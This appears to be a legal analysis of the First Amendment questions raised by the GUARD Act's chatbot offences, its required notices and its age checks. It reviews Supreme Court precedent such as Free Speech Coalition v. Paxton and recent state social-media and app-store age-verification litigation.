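The reported text avoids most of this problem. It limits both offences to minors and covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" them, wording closer to that of ordinary criminal law. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld an immigration law against anyone who "encourages or induces" unlawful residence. The Court read those words to cover only deliberately soliciting or helping with specific unlawful acts. A court could similarly read the GUARD Act to cover a chatbot that urges a 15-year-old to hurt herself but not one that discusses the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*. But suicide is generally not a crime, so the government might have to defend that part of the offence as a way of protecting minors instead of relying on its power to punish solicitation of crimes.

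The sexual-content offence is also narrower, and a plain explanation of contraception should now fall outside it. But it still covers erotic descriptions, which could include some protected speech. The government has broad power to keep sexual material from minors if it lacks serious value for them, but the reported text makes no exception for work that has such value. The offence might cover a chatbot that helped a 17-year-old write a literary novel with an erotic scene.

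Coleman adds that developers can't predict or control everything their chatbots say, so they will block more speech than the bill forbids. This was a strong objection to the introduced text, since any chatbot with unpredictable replies poses some risk. It is weaker against the reported text, under which risk alone is not enough.

The reported text sets no minimum rate of failure. Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot gives a minor a forbidden reply once in every million conversations. If minors have 50 million conversations with it each month, the company should expect about 50 such replies a month. A prosecutor could argue that the company knows its chatbot does this. The company could answer that it has reduced the problem as far as it can and is not reckless, but either knowledge or recklessness is enough for the offence. A company that tests its chatbot could therefore be in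 a worse legal position than one that doesn't.

Coleman also fears that the bill would make chatbots with different characters sound the same. The offences in the reported text leave developers free to give adults any kind of chatbot, but the required notices affect every user.

### Required notices

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Brown and Coleman both say the bill's notices would make chatbots deliver the government's messages. Brown describes the introduced text's reminders, every 30 minutes, that the chatbot is not human. A user would see that notice four times in a conversation lasting an hour and 45 minutes, but only once, at the start, under the reported text. Neither version defines a conversation, so an app with a single endless thread might argue that it has to show the notice only once.

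Coleman's complaint that the messages would appear in every interaction is more accurate for both versions of the bill. The U.S. Senate committee kept the notice about professional services almost unchanged. Every chatbot must disclose, at the start of each conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals", that it does not offer professional services in medicine, law, finance or psychology, and that people who need such advice should go to someone with a licence.

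A law that makes someone deliver a message usually faces strict scrutiny, but the government has more freedom to require commercial disclosures. The main case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, a lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission. It held that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Thayer thinks a notice that a chatbot is an AI would meet this test.

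*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of the test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the centres were likely to win against both requirements. It held that *Zauderer* did not apply to the abortion notice, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own and abortion was a controversial subject.

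The notice for unlicensed centres failed even assuming *Zauderer* applied. California had not shown that clients mistook the centres for licensed clinics, and the notice was a heavy burden to display. A billboard that said only "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement beside it, in as many as 13 languages in some places. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

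Companies could argue that *Zauderer* does not apply to chatbots, because the case was about an advertisement and a conversation about grief is not advertising. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court applied a stricter test to a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of their past collections had gone to charity. It reasoned that the sales pitch was inseparable from protected speech. But the Court also said that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A notice that a chatbot is not human similarly tells people what they are dealing with.

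The non-human notice would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. It is true, short and about the product itself. Garcia's complaint also alleged that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people. The bill does not appear to require the notice to be part of the chatbot's replies, so a company could put it in a banner above the conversation, where it would resemble a product label.

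The professional-services notice is harder to defend. Its first half is true of most chatbots but could be false for one that a registered investment adviser uses to give financial advice. Its second half is a recommendation, and someone who has a small dispute over a rental deposit and can't afford a lawyer might reasonably disagree with it. The government could compare this recommendation to the advice on medicine packets to consult a doctor, which people rarely regard as political.

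Congress would have better evidence than California had in *NIFLA*, because one of the characters Setzer talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist. But that evidence concerns chatbots that pose as professionals, and the notice would also appear repeatedly in unrelated conversations, such as one about planning a dinner menu. Neither text's findings mention professional advice. A court might well uphold the notice for chatbots that discuss health or law and find it unduly burdensome for others. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the notice only when a conversation turns to one of the listed subjects.

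A company could challenge the notices even if courts decided that chatbot output is not speech, because it would be objecting to a message the government had written. In an earlier challenge to SB 976, Davila left the rules on personalised feeds in force but blocked a section that required platforms to make disclosures.

Both texts also forbid a chatbot from representing itself as a licensed professional. The government can punish a company for deceiving a customer who wants a real therapist. A chatbot playing a ship's doctor in an adventure story deceives nobody, but neither text has an exception for fiction.

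## What the Supreme Court has held about age checks

Even if talking to a chatbot is protected speech, Congress may be able to require an age check for it. The Supreme Court has upheld an age check for online speech once, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which concerned pornography. How far the ruling extends depends on earlier cases about what the government may keep from children and how much it may burden adults in doing so.

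### Sexual material and minors

In October 1965 Sam Ginsberg, a shop owner on Long Island, sold four "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. A judge convicted him under a New York law that made it a crime to sell such magazines to anyone under 17. Ginsberg could lawfully have sold them to adults, because they were not obscene by adult standards. He argued that the right to read about sex could not depend on the reader's age.

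The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a narrow category of sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states define that category more broadly for minors. New York's definition covered pictures that appealed mainly to minors' "prurient, shameful or morbid interest", offended adult standards of what was suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for them.

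Since minors had no right to this material, New York needed only a rational reason to ban its sale to them. Its legislature had declared that such pictures impaired young people's moral development. Justice William Brennan thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact, but the claim was rational enough to justify the ban. He noted that parents could still buy the magazines for their children. The law also excused sellers who made an honest mistake about a customer's age after a reasonable attempt to learn it. That gave shops a reason to check ages, but the Court did not discuss the burden such checks put on adult customers.

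In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on books that tended to corrupt the young, because the ban also kept the books from adults. A state may keep some sexual material from minors, but not by banning it for everyone.

### Two federal internet laws

Congress twice tried to keep sexual material from children online, and the Court stopped both laws because of the burden they placed on adults. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to a minor, or to display "patently offensive" ones where a minor could see them, but it gave a defence to anyone who used certain age checks. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, the Court found that this defence was often of little use, because many speakers had no effective way to keep minors out without also keeping adults out. The law also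 covered a great deal of material with serious educational value, and the Court held that it failed strict scrutiny.

Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. This law covered only commercial posting of material "harmful to minors", which it defined by adapting the obscenity test as *Ginsberg* allowed. Sites that checked ages by credit card or digital certificate had a defence. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court left a preliminary injunction against the law in place because the government had not shown that age checks would work better than encouraging parents to install filtering software, an approach that would burden adults less. Both sides had agreed that strict scrutiny applied, which became important in 2025.

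### Violent video games

In 2005, California tried to extend *Ginsberg* from sex to violence with a law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The law's definition of a violent game closely followed New York's definition. It covered games that appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", offended community standards of what was suitable for minors and lacked serious value for them.

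In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that obscenity covers only sexual conduct, and that a legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech because it thinks the speech harmful. California might have done better if the country had a tradition of shielding children from violent stories, but Scalia found none. He cited violence in well-known children's stories, including "Hansel and Gretel," in which the children kill their captor by baking her in an oven.

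Minors therefore had a right to the games. Scalia accepted that a state may protect children from harm, but said this did not give it a "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California argued that games were different because players take part in the violence. Scalia replied that children had been deciding the plots of choose-your-own-adventure books since at least 1969, and that games differed from books only in how much the player takes part.

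The Court applied strict scrutiny even though the law left adults free to buy the games. California's studies showed correlation, not causation, and the effects they reported were about as large as those of Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the state did not restrict. The industry's own ratings already helped parents control what their children bought. Scalia also rejected the idea that minors may hear speech only with a parent's prior consent. He wrote that a state could perhaps require concert promoters to turn away minors whose parents had forbidden them to go, but it could not ban minors from political rallies unless their parents had agreed in writing.

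Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was imprecise. He warned his colleagues not to assume that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an old one.

### The Texas law

In 2023 Texas passed H.B. 1181, which applies to commercial websites if more than one-third of their material is "sexual material harmful to minors". The definition is the adult obscenity test adjusted for minors, again following *Ginsberg*. A covered site must verify that visitors are at least 18 using government ID or "transactional data", such as records of a job or mortgage. A site that fails to do so faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time the Court ruled.

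The one-third threshold has odd effects, because a site that is 30% pornography need not check anyone's age, while a site that is 40% pornography must check visitors who want to see the pornography. The two sides disagreed about whether the second site must also check people who want only the other 60%, and the Court did not settle the point.

A trade association, several companies that run pornography sites and a performer challenged the law on its face. A district judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because filtering software would be less restrictive. An appeals court asked only whether Texas had a rational reason for the law, and lifted the injunction. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, a standard that neither Texas nor the challengers had argued for.

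### How the majority reached intermediate scrutiny

Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion rests on a chain of five steps:

1. The First Amendment only partly protects material that is obscene for minors but not for adults. States may keep it from minors but not from adults.
2. A power to forbid something includes the ordinary means of enforcing the ban.
3. Proof of age is an ordinary means. Texas requires it for alcohol, lottery tickets and tattoos, and also for handgun licences, voter registration and marriage. It matters even more online, because a website can't look at its visitors as a shop assistant can.
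4. Nobody, adult or child, therefore has a right to see this material without first proving their age.
5. What the law regulates directly, seeing the material without proof of age, is unprotected. It burdens adults' right to see the material only incidentally, and an incidental burden calls for intermediate scrutiny.

"Incidental" is a legal term here for a burden that results from a rule against something the government may forbid. The burden can still be widespread, since every adult who visits a covered site has to pass the check. Thomas took the idea from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. The Court reasoned that the government could forbid people to destroy draft cards, and that the effect on his protest was incidental. In Thomas's view, the government may likewise forbid people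 to enter a pornography site without proving their age, even though the rule also affects something the Constitution protects.

Thomas thought strict scrutiny would threaten every age-check law, including in-store rules that nobody had ever challenged. By his count, the Supreme Court had upheld only one law under strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case, a ban on material support for foreign terrorist groups. But he rejected the rational-basis test that Texas wanted, because he wanted a test strict enough to block rules such as requiring an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age. Texas had conceded that it could not impose that requirement.

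The Texas law easily passed the test the Court chose. Protecting children from sexual material is an important interest, and the law served that interest better than no law would. Texas did not have to use the least restrictive method, even if filters would have worked as well or better. It also did not have to cover search engines and social media, where children can find pornography too.

### Privacy in the majority opinion

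Thomas discussed privacy in one paragraph and a footnote. He reasoned that users send their proof of age only to the website or the verifier it hires, and that both have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". He added that the stigma attached to pornography had never exempted the industry from valid regulation, and that some sites had been checking ages for decades. In the footnote, he left open whether Texas allows face scans, which the challengers considered more private, because he found checks using ID and transactional data acceptable either way.

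The point about incentives is weak, because Discord had the same incentive and its breach came to light less than four months after the ruling. Texas also bars companies from keeping identifying information from the checks, but Thomas did not mention this, so his reasoning doesn't seem to depend on a law having strict data rules. A later court could still treat a law without such rules as more burdensome.

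### What the majority did with *Reno* and *Ashcroft*

Strict scrutiny applied to the two federal laws, so the Court needed a reason to give the Texas law an easier test. Thomas's reason was that the federal laws were bans, whereas the Texas law lets adults in once they have proved their age. The age-check defence in *Reno* was illusory because the technology to check ages did not exist. The one in *Ashcroft* was usable, but because it was only a defence, prosecutors could still charge a site that had checked every visitor and leave it to prove this at trial. In Texas, the state has to prove that the site failed to check.

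He also argued that the Court in *Ashcroft* never had to choose a test, because the parties had agreed on one. He stressed how much had changed since 1999, when two in five American households had internet access. In 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone. The Court did not overrule either case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the Court applied a less stringent test to Texas than it had to the federal law in 2004.

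### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that minors have no right to the material and that Texas has a compelling reason to keep it from them. She thought the law might survive strict scrutiny, since filters may not work as well as age checks. But if another method protected children just as well and burdened adults less, she would require Texas to use it, while the majority would let Texas keep its law.

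Kagan argued that adults have a right to see the material but must reveal their viewing habits to a website to exercise it. The website might sell that information, be hacked or receive a subpoena, so she did not think the check was like showing a licence at the door of a club. The checks also cost the website at least $40,000 per 100,000, according to the district court. Because the law imposes these burdens based on what the site shows, she thought the ordinary rules called for strict scrutiny.

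Kagan thought the majority's fourth step was circular. Thomas had defined adults' right to see the material as already subject to an age check, and then concluded that the check did not directly burden the right. Thomas replied that Kagan was the one assuming her conclusion. He pointed out that Ginsberg was an adult seller, and that the Court had not applied strict scrutiny when it let New York restrict him because of what his magazines showed.

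She also rejected the comparison with draft cards. The law in *O'Brien* applied to anyone who destroyed a card, whether in protest or in private, so it regulated conduct. H.B. 1181 applies to a website only because of what the site communicates.

Kagan's best evidence was *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), which concerned a law that restricted sexually oriented cable channels to the hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The Court said the law was not a complete prohibition but applied strict scrutiny because burdens based on content must pass the same test as bans. Thomas answered that the law had banned between 30% and 50% of adult programming, and that anything the Court said about lesser burdens was not binding. Kagan gave the example of a law that made people identify themselves before visiting websites about the Supreme Court, which would face strict scrutiny even though it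 didn't ban any speech.

Kagan has the better reading of the earlier cases. A commercial site that checked ages under the 1998 federal law could serve adults much as it can in Texas, and if it keeps good records, it matters little whether age checks are a defence or the state must prove they were missing. Thomas is more persuasive about shops, because a strict test would make it harder to defend ID rules that hardly anyone objects to. The choice of test may not have changed the result for Texas. *Free Speech Coalition Brings Text, History, and Tradition* (2025), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the law was valid under any of the three tests. The choice of test matters more for a law that has a less burdensome alternative.

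### The premise behind the result

The result in *Paxton* depends on the premises that minors have no right to the material and that adults have no right to avoid proving their age to get it. Thomas derived the second premise from the first. He reasoned that Texas may check adults' ages because it may keep the material from minors and needs some way to tell the two groups apart.

A state might instead require age checks on websites where more than one-third of the material is violent. Under *Brown*, a 15-year-old has a right to see that material, and the table shows how that right would affect each step of the reasoning.

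| Step | Material obscene for minors | Violent material |
|---|---|---|
| Can the state keep it from minors? | Yes, for any rational reason | Only if the ban survives strict scrutiny |
| Does that power include checking ages? | Yes | There is ordinarily no such power to enforce |
| Does an adult have a right to see it without proof of age? | No | Yes, unless the state can justify the check |
| How does the check burden adults? | Incidentally | Directly, because of the content |
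| Which test applies? | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |

The state would also burden two groups instead of one. Adults would have to prove their age to see material they have a right to see, and the 15-year-old would lose access to it.

Strict scrutiny would not invalidate every such law, and Kagan thought a carefully drafted age check could survive it. A content-neutral law would normally face only intermediate scrutiny. But under either standard, the government could not rely on *Ginsberg* to show that minors have no right to the speech.

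### Two readings of *Paxton*

Lawyers disagree about whether *Paxton* applies only to sexual material or to age checks in general. The broad reading relies most on Thomas's sentence that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", which does not mention sex. His examples in the third step go well beyond pornography, and some, such as voting and owning a gun, involve fundamental rights. He warned that strict scrutiny would cast doubt on "all age-verification requirements". He also wrote that the Court had never considered whether burdens "aimed at distinguishing children from adults" directly regulate adults' speech. If earlier cases left that open, a government could argue that checking ages is an ordinary burden whatever the speech is about.

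The text better supports the narrow reading. In a footnote to that last passage, Thomas agreed with Kagan that, for "fully protected speech", it "makes no difference to the level of scrutiny" whether a law bans the speech or burdens it. He wrote that the difference matters when the First Amendment only partly protects the speech. He added in another footnote that a burden on merely "indecent" speech might trigger strict scrutiny even when a similar burden on speech obscene for minors does not. Neither footnote would make much sense if the majority had meant to approve age checks for all speech.

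The sentence about avoiding age verification also looks narrower in context. The two sentences before it concern adults' right to see speech that is obscene only for minors, and Thomas had just argued that states may withhold that speech from minors. Although he had dissented in *Brown*, he cited it twice without criticism, once as an example of strict scrutiny applied to a law restricting what minors could buy. He ended his opinion by saying that the Texas law requires proof of age for "speech that is obscene to children" and is "therefore" subject only to intermediate scrutiny.

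Critics of the ruling disagree about how dangerous it is. AEI's *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* calls the majority's basis for avoiding strict scrutiny "extremely limited". Techdirt's *The Conservatives On The Supreme Court Are So Scared Of Nudity* accepts that the majority tried to confine its reasoning to obscenity, but argues that the idea of partly protected speech is "infinitely expandable", because a government can always claim that a burden is built into the right.

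*Brown* makes that kind of expansion difficult. Without a historical tradition of restricting it, a legislature can't declare a new kind of speech off limits to minors and then treat it as partly protected for adults. The Volokh Conspiracy noted in a post on the day of the *Paxton* ruling that the Court had refused to extend the exception for sexual material even to violence. The Court could still recognise another category or overrule *Brown*. Only two of the five justices in the *Brown* majority, Kagan and Sotomayor, were still on the Court by 2025, and both dissented in *Paxton*.

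The narrow reading limits when *Paxton* leads to intermediate scrutiny, but the rest of the opinion can still be relevant to other kinds of speech. If a court applies intermediate scrutiny to an age check for another reason, such as finding the law content-neutral, the government can cite Thomas's reasoning that ID checks are a legitimate method and that a better alternative does not make them invalid.

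## How courts have ruled on age checks for ordinary speech

Several states now require age checks or parental consent for social media and app stores, where most of the speech is lawful for people of any age. Of the laws courts have reviewed, these are the most similar to the GUARD Act. Trial judges have blocked many of them, but federal appeals courts have let several take effect, mostly without finally deciding whether they are constitutional.

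The two most fully reasoned rulings for states, in the Ohio and Texas cases, rely little on the broad reading of *Paxton*. Both cite *Paxton* for how the legal tests work, and neither treats it as a general approval of age checks.

| State | What the law requires | Ruling | Test and main reason | Interim or final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | Age checks on social media; parental consent for minors | Supreme Court left the law in force, August 2025 | The Court gave no reasons | Interim |
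| Virginia | Age checks; one hour a day per platform for under-16s unless a parent agrees to more | District court blocked it, February 2026 | Strict scrutiny; less restrictive alternatives | Interim, under appeal |
| Ohio | Parental consent for under-16s on social media | Sixth Circuit ruled for the state, June 2026 | Two of three judges applied strict scrutiny but split on whether the law passed; the facial challenge failed | Final judgment, on hold in August |
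| Nebraska | Age checks, parental consent and a monitoring dashboard | District court blocked the first two, June 2026 | They probably violate users' and companies' speech rights | Interim |
| Texas | Age checks for all app-store users; parental consent for most downloads by minors | Supreme Court left the law in force, July 2026 | The Court gave no reasons; the Fifth Circuit had applied intermediate scrutiny | Interim |
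| Georgia | Age checks for all social media users; parental consent for under-16s | Eleventh Circuit ruled for the state, October 2026 | Too little evidence for a facial challenge | Interim |

### Why Mississippi could enforce its law

In June 2025, a district judge blocked Mississippi from enforcing its law against several NetChoice members. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, suspended the injunction, and on August 14, 2025, the Supreme Court refused NetChoice's request to restore it. Neither court explained its decision.

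Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal, but wrote that enforcing the law "would likely violate" the First Amendment under the Court's precedents. He thought that NetChoice would probably win in the end, but that it had not shown that the balance of harm favoured blocking the law in the meantime. He did not say what evidence was missing. The dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Ohio case, quotes his statement about the First Amendment.

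Kavanaugh, the only justice to give an opinion, thought the law was probably unconstitutional, but he wrote only for himself. The Court's refusal did not mean that the law was valid, but even an interim order can change what people are able to read. The social networks Bluesky and Nextdoor soon announced that they would block all internet addresses in Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025), so adults there stood to lose access to both services because of the law.

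### The injunctions in Virginia and Nebraska

Under Virginia's law, a 15-year-old who spent an hour watching a political debate on a platform could not post about it there until the next day, unless a parent had agreed to a longer limit. NetChoice sued in November 2025, arguing that parents already have tools to limit their children's use, as MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues Virginia Over Law Limiting Teens' Social Media Use* reported.

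A federal court in Virginia blocked the law on February 27, 2026. The court applied strict scrutiny and asked whether the state had less restrictive alternatives, as well as whether the limit would work. Virginia appealed, and the case reached the Fourth Circuit in March.

In Nebraska, Judge John Gerrard blocked a social media law's age checks and parental-consent rules, but let the state enforce the law's requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor posts and messages from a minor's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). A dashboard may make teenagers more careful about what they write, but it doesn't stop them from opening an account or require adults to prove their age.

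### Three opinions on Ohio's law

Ohio's law covers sites where people can interact, build profiles, list their connections and post content, if the site targets children under 16 or children that age can reasonably be expected to use it. A company must get a parent's verifiable consent before a child agrees to its terms of service. Without consent, it must deny the child access. Fines start at up to $1,000 a day and can eventually reach $10,000 a day.

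Ohio's law does not mention age checks. The state's lawyer told the trial court that companies could rely on what users said about their age, and had no duty to investigate if a child "fibs". But NetChoice says on its website that the law makes all Ohioans hand over sensitive personal data. The state's reading burdens adults less, and it makes the case a weak precedent for laws that require everyone to prove their age.

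A district judge struck down the law in April 2025 and permanently barred Ohio from enforcing it. On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit reversed that final judgment 2–1 and ordered judgment for the state. NetChoice incorrectly says on its website that the court vacated a preliminary injunction.

Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, thought the law was content-based because officials could consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether it was likely to attract children. He also pointed to the law's exemption for sites where users could only comment on stories from established news outlets. He therefore applied strict scrutiny but concluded that the law survived it.

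Clay thought Ohio had much better evidence of harm than California had in *Brown*, the video-game case. One study of 6,595 adolescents found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health. Another, which used Facebook's gradual arrival at US colleges as a natural experiment, found that depression rose 9% and anxiety 12% above their earlier levels. But college students are older than the children Ohio wanted to protect, and most research in the field shows only correlation, according to the US Surgeon General's advisory that cites both studies.

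He also thought parental consent suited the problem, because if the harm comes from children using social media without supervision, involving a parent at the start should reduce it. But he did not think every consent rule would be constitutional. A state could not, for example, use one to censor information about American history or medical services.

Judge Alice Batchelder voted with Clay but did not decide whether the law satisfied the First Amendment. She thought NetChoice, which had brought only a facial challenge, had not produced the evidence that *Moody* requires. Both sides had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which they can demand evidence from each other. After the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, the trial judge asked whether they needed to add to the record, and NetChoice said the record was sufficient. Batchelder also doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test.

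Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it. A parent had to consent only once, and the child could then use the site all night without further supervision. Ohio could instead have banned the contract terms it considered unfair to children. Ritz also asked how a company would know that someone who called its consent line was the child's parent.

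Two of the three judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, and only Clay held that the law survived it. Ritz raised an objection that applies to Clay's attempt to distinguish *Brown*. Clay said that Ohio's law, unlike California's, did not restrict what subjects children could see, but he had applied strict scrutiny because the law treated news differently from other subjects. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the result an "unusual setback" for NetChoice.

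The Sixth Circuit refused on August 5 to reconsider the case, according to MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026). But on August 17 it said Ohio could not yet enforce the law, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026).

NetChoice plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. It previewed its arguments in an October filing, but its petition was still "upcoming" on October 23, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). The petition was ordinarily due on November 3, but a justice can extend that deadline by up to 60 days. If the Court takes the case, it could rule on parental consent without saying much about age checks, because Ohio's law does not expressly require them.

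### Texas's app-store law

Texas's App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify every user's age, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's consent to download most apps, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). Developers must also give their apps age ratings. An adult has to pass an age check to download a newspaper's app, even though the newspaper is lawful for children too.

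Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law on December 23, 2025, in cases brought by students and a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026). He applied strict scrutiny and compared the law to one requiring every bookshop to check its customers' ages at the door. On June 4, 2026, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel suspended his injunctions during the appeal (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026).

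The appeals court thought the law regulated, at most, speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Such speech receives less protection than a political argument or a novel, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that even a free app involves a transaction, because users give the app their data in exchange for using it and accept terms of service, some of which make minors give up the right to sue in court. Texas therefore needed only a "reasonable fit" between its rules and its aim of protecting children, and the court thought Texas had probably shown one.

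This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, which the order does not mention. The California law in that case also covered commercial transactions, the sale and rental of video games, but the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny. The Fifth Circuit feared that companies could otherwise avoid ordinary commercial rules by including some speech in a sale. That concern is fair when the speech is incidental to the product, but for many apps the speech is the main thing the customer wants. Michigan Public reported that Texas told a lower court its legislators wanted to keep minors from seeing "harmful" material, which suggests that the law was at least partly about content.

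The judges wrote little about adults in the order. They called the burden on app stores and developers minimal, because the law requires only "commercially reasonable" checks, but they did not discuss the burden on an adult who wants to download an app without proving their age. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the sentence that granted the stay, so two judges supported the reasoning.

Both groups of challengers asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay, and it refused on July 6. Its one-sentence orders, *Computer & Communications Indus. Assn. v. Paxton* (2026) and *SEAT v. Paxton* (2026), record no dissent. Texas can enforce its law while the lawsuits continue, but the Court has not ruled on whether the law is constitutional. CCIA expected an expedited hearing in August. It had also challenged a similar Utah law in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah’s App Store Age Gate Law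 Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

### Georgia and Florida

Georgia's social media law resembles the GUARD Act more closely than Ohio's does, because it requires platforms to verify every user's age. It also limits the personal data that platforms can use to advertise to children under 16.

Judge Amy Totenberg blocked the law in June 2025, partly because of its effects on anonymous speech and minors' rights, Fortune (2025) reported. On October 15, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, ruled for the state because NetChoice had not provided enough evidence for a facial challenge, according to long extracts published by Reason. The ruling did not rest on a finding that the age checks were constitutional.

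NetChoice had named Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and several other covered sites, but had not given the court a full list of its members that the law would affect. It also had not named any covered sites that host unprotected speech. The judges said they could not compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones on that record. They noted that the Supreme Court had faulted their own court in *Moody* for focusing on a law's most obvious applications.

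Totenberg had also found the phrase "commercially reasonable" too vague a standard for age checks. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that finding because NetChoice had never made the argument. It did not decide whether the phrase, which the GUARD Act also uses, is clear enough.

Florida has won twice in the Eleventh Circuit in defending its social media law. The law bars children under 14 from opening accounts on certain platforms, Washington County News reported. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), a divided panel applied intermediate scrutiny and let Florida enforce the law during its appeal. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote in dissent that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online. By mid-October 2026, the court had also overturned the injunction against the law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media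 Teen Ban*.

NetChoice fared better before trial judges than in these appeals court decisions. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, pointed out that NetChoice had also won injunctions against laws in Louisiana and Utah.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

None of these rulings concerns a chatbot. A decision on a state law requiring age checks for AI companions would be a closer precedent.

In *Garcia* and similar cases, families have sued chatbot companies over harm to children, and states have begun to sue as well. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* says that state attorneys general are concerned about how easily minors can use chatbots and about age-inappropriate conversations. A company can raise the First Amendment as a defence, as Character Technologies did. But the court must decide whether the company is responsible for harm, not whether the government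 can make an adult prove their age.

### Content, contracts and design

Judges often disagree about the right test because they disagree about what a law regulates. A law's exceptions can be enough to make it content-based. Under Ohio's law, a 14-year-old would need a parent's consent to join a general discussion site to talk about current events, but not to join a site to comment on an established newspaper's articles about the same events. That preference for news was one reason Clay and Ritz applied strict scrutiny.

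Texas's law exempts certain emergency-service apps and apps from nonprofits that run standardised tests for college admission. Pitman treated these exceptions as part of the definition of what the whole law covered. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the exceptions applied only to parental consent, and it thought neither was likely to be content-based. It added that a court could strike out the testing exception and leave the rest of the law in force. A legislature can therefore reduce the risk to a law by keeping exceptions out of the definition of what the law covers.

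States can also argue for an easier test by saying that a law regulates contracts. Ohio said it was regulating the agreements children make with social media companies, and Batchelder described its law as consumer protection. Clay accepted that protecting children from unfair contracts was a legitimate aim but still applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened speech. Clay's approach is better because almost every online service has terms of use. If those terms were enough to turn a speech restriction into a contract rule, states could also get the easier test for restrictions on online newspapers and libraries.

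States can also argue that they are regulating a product's design. Ohio's evidence concerned features such as endless scrolling, notifications and algorithms that choose posts to hold a user's attention. A judge took a related view of personalised feeds in the California SB 976 case. But design and expression can be hard to separate. Clay recognised that platforms use some of the same algorithms to make editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects, and to keep children online, which Ohio considered harmful.

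### The difficulty of facial challenges

*Moody* has made it much harder for a trade group to get a whole law struck down in one case. A social media law may apply to a feed that a company curates, a private messaging service and a forum that shows posts in order. The company is expressing itself when it curates the feed, but perhaps not when it delivers a private message. A court that looks only at the company's rights may therefore reach different conclusions for different services.

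Ritz thought this was unnecessary in the Ohio case because every covered site had to turn away children who lacked consent, so the burden on children was much the same on each site. Batchelder answered that this argument worked only if NetChoice could assert the children's rights. She and Clay held that it could not, because they thought its members' interests conflicted with those of their young users. One study in the record estimated that six large platforms earned nearly $11 billion a year from advertising to US minors.

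Ritz replied that a financial interest does not disqualify a company from asserting its users' rights. He relied on the beer seller case that Judge Conway had used in *Garcia*. That seller also stood to profit from young customers. The Fifth Circuit had let NetChoice do so at an earlier stage of the Mississippi case, so the appeals courts now disagree on whether a company can assert its users' rights. Such disagreements are a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

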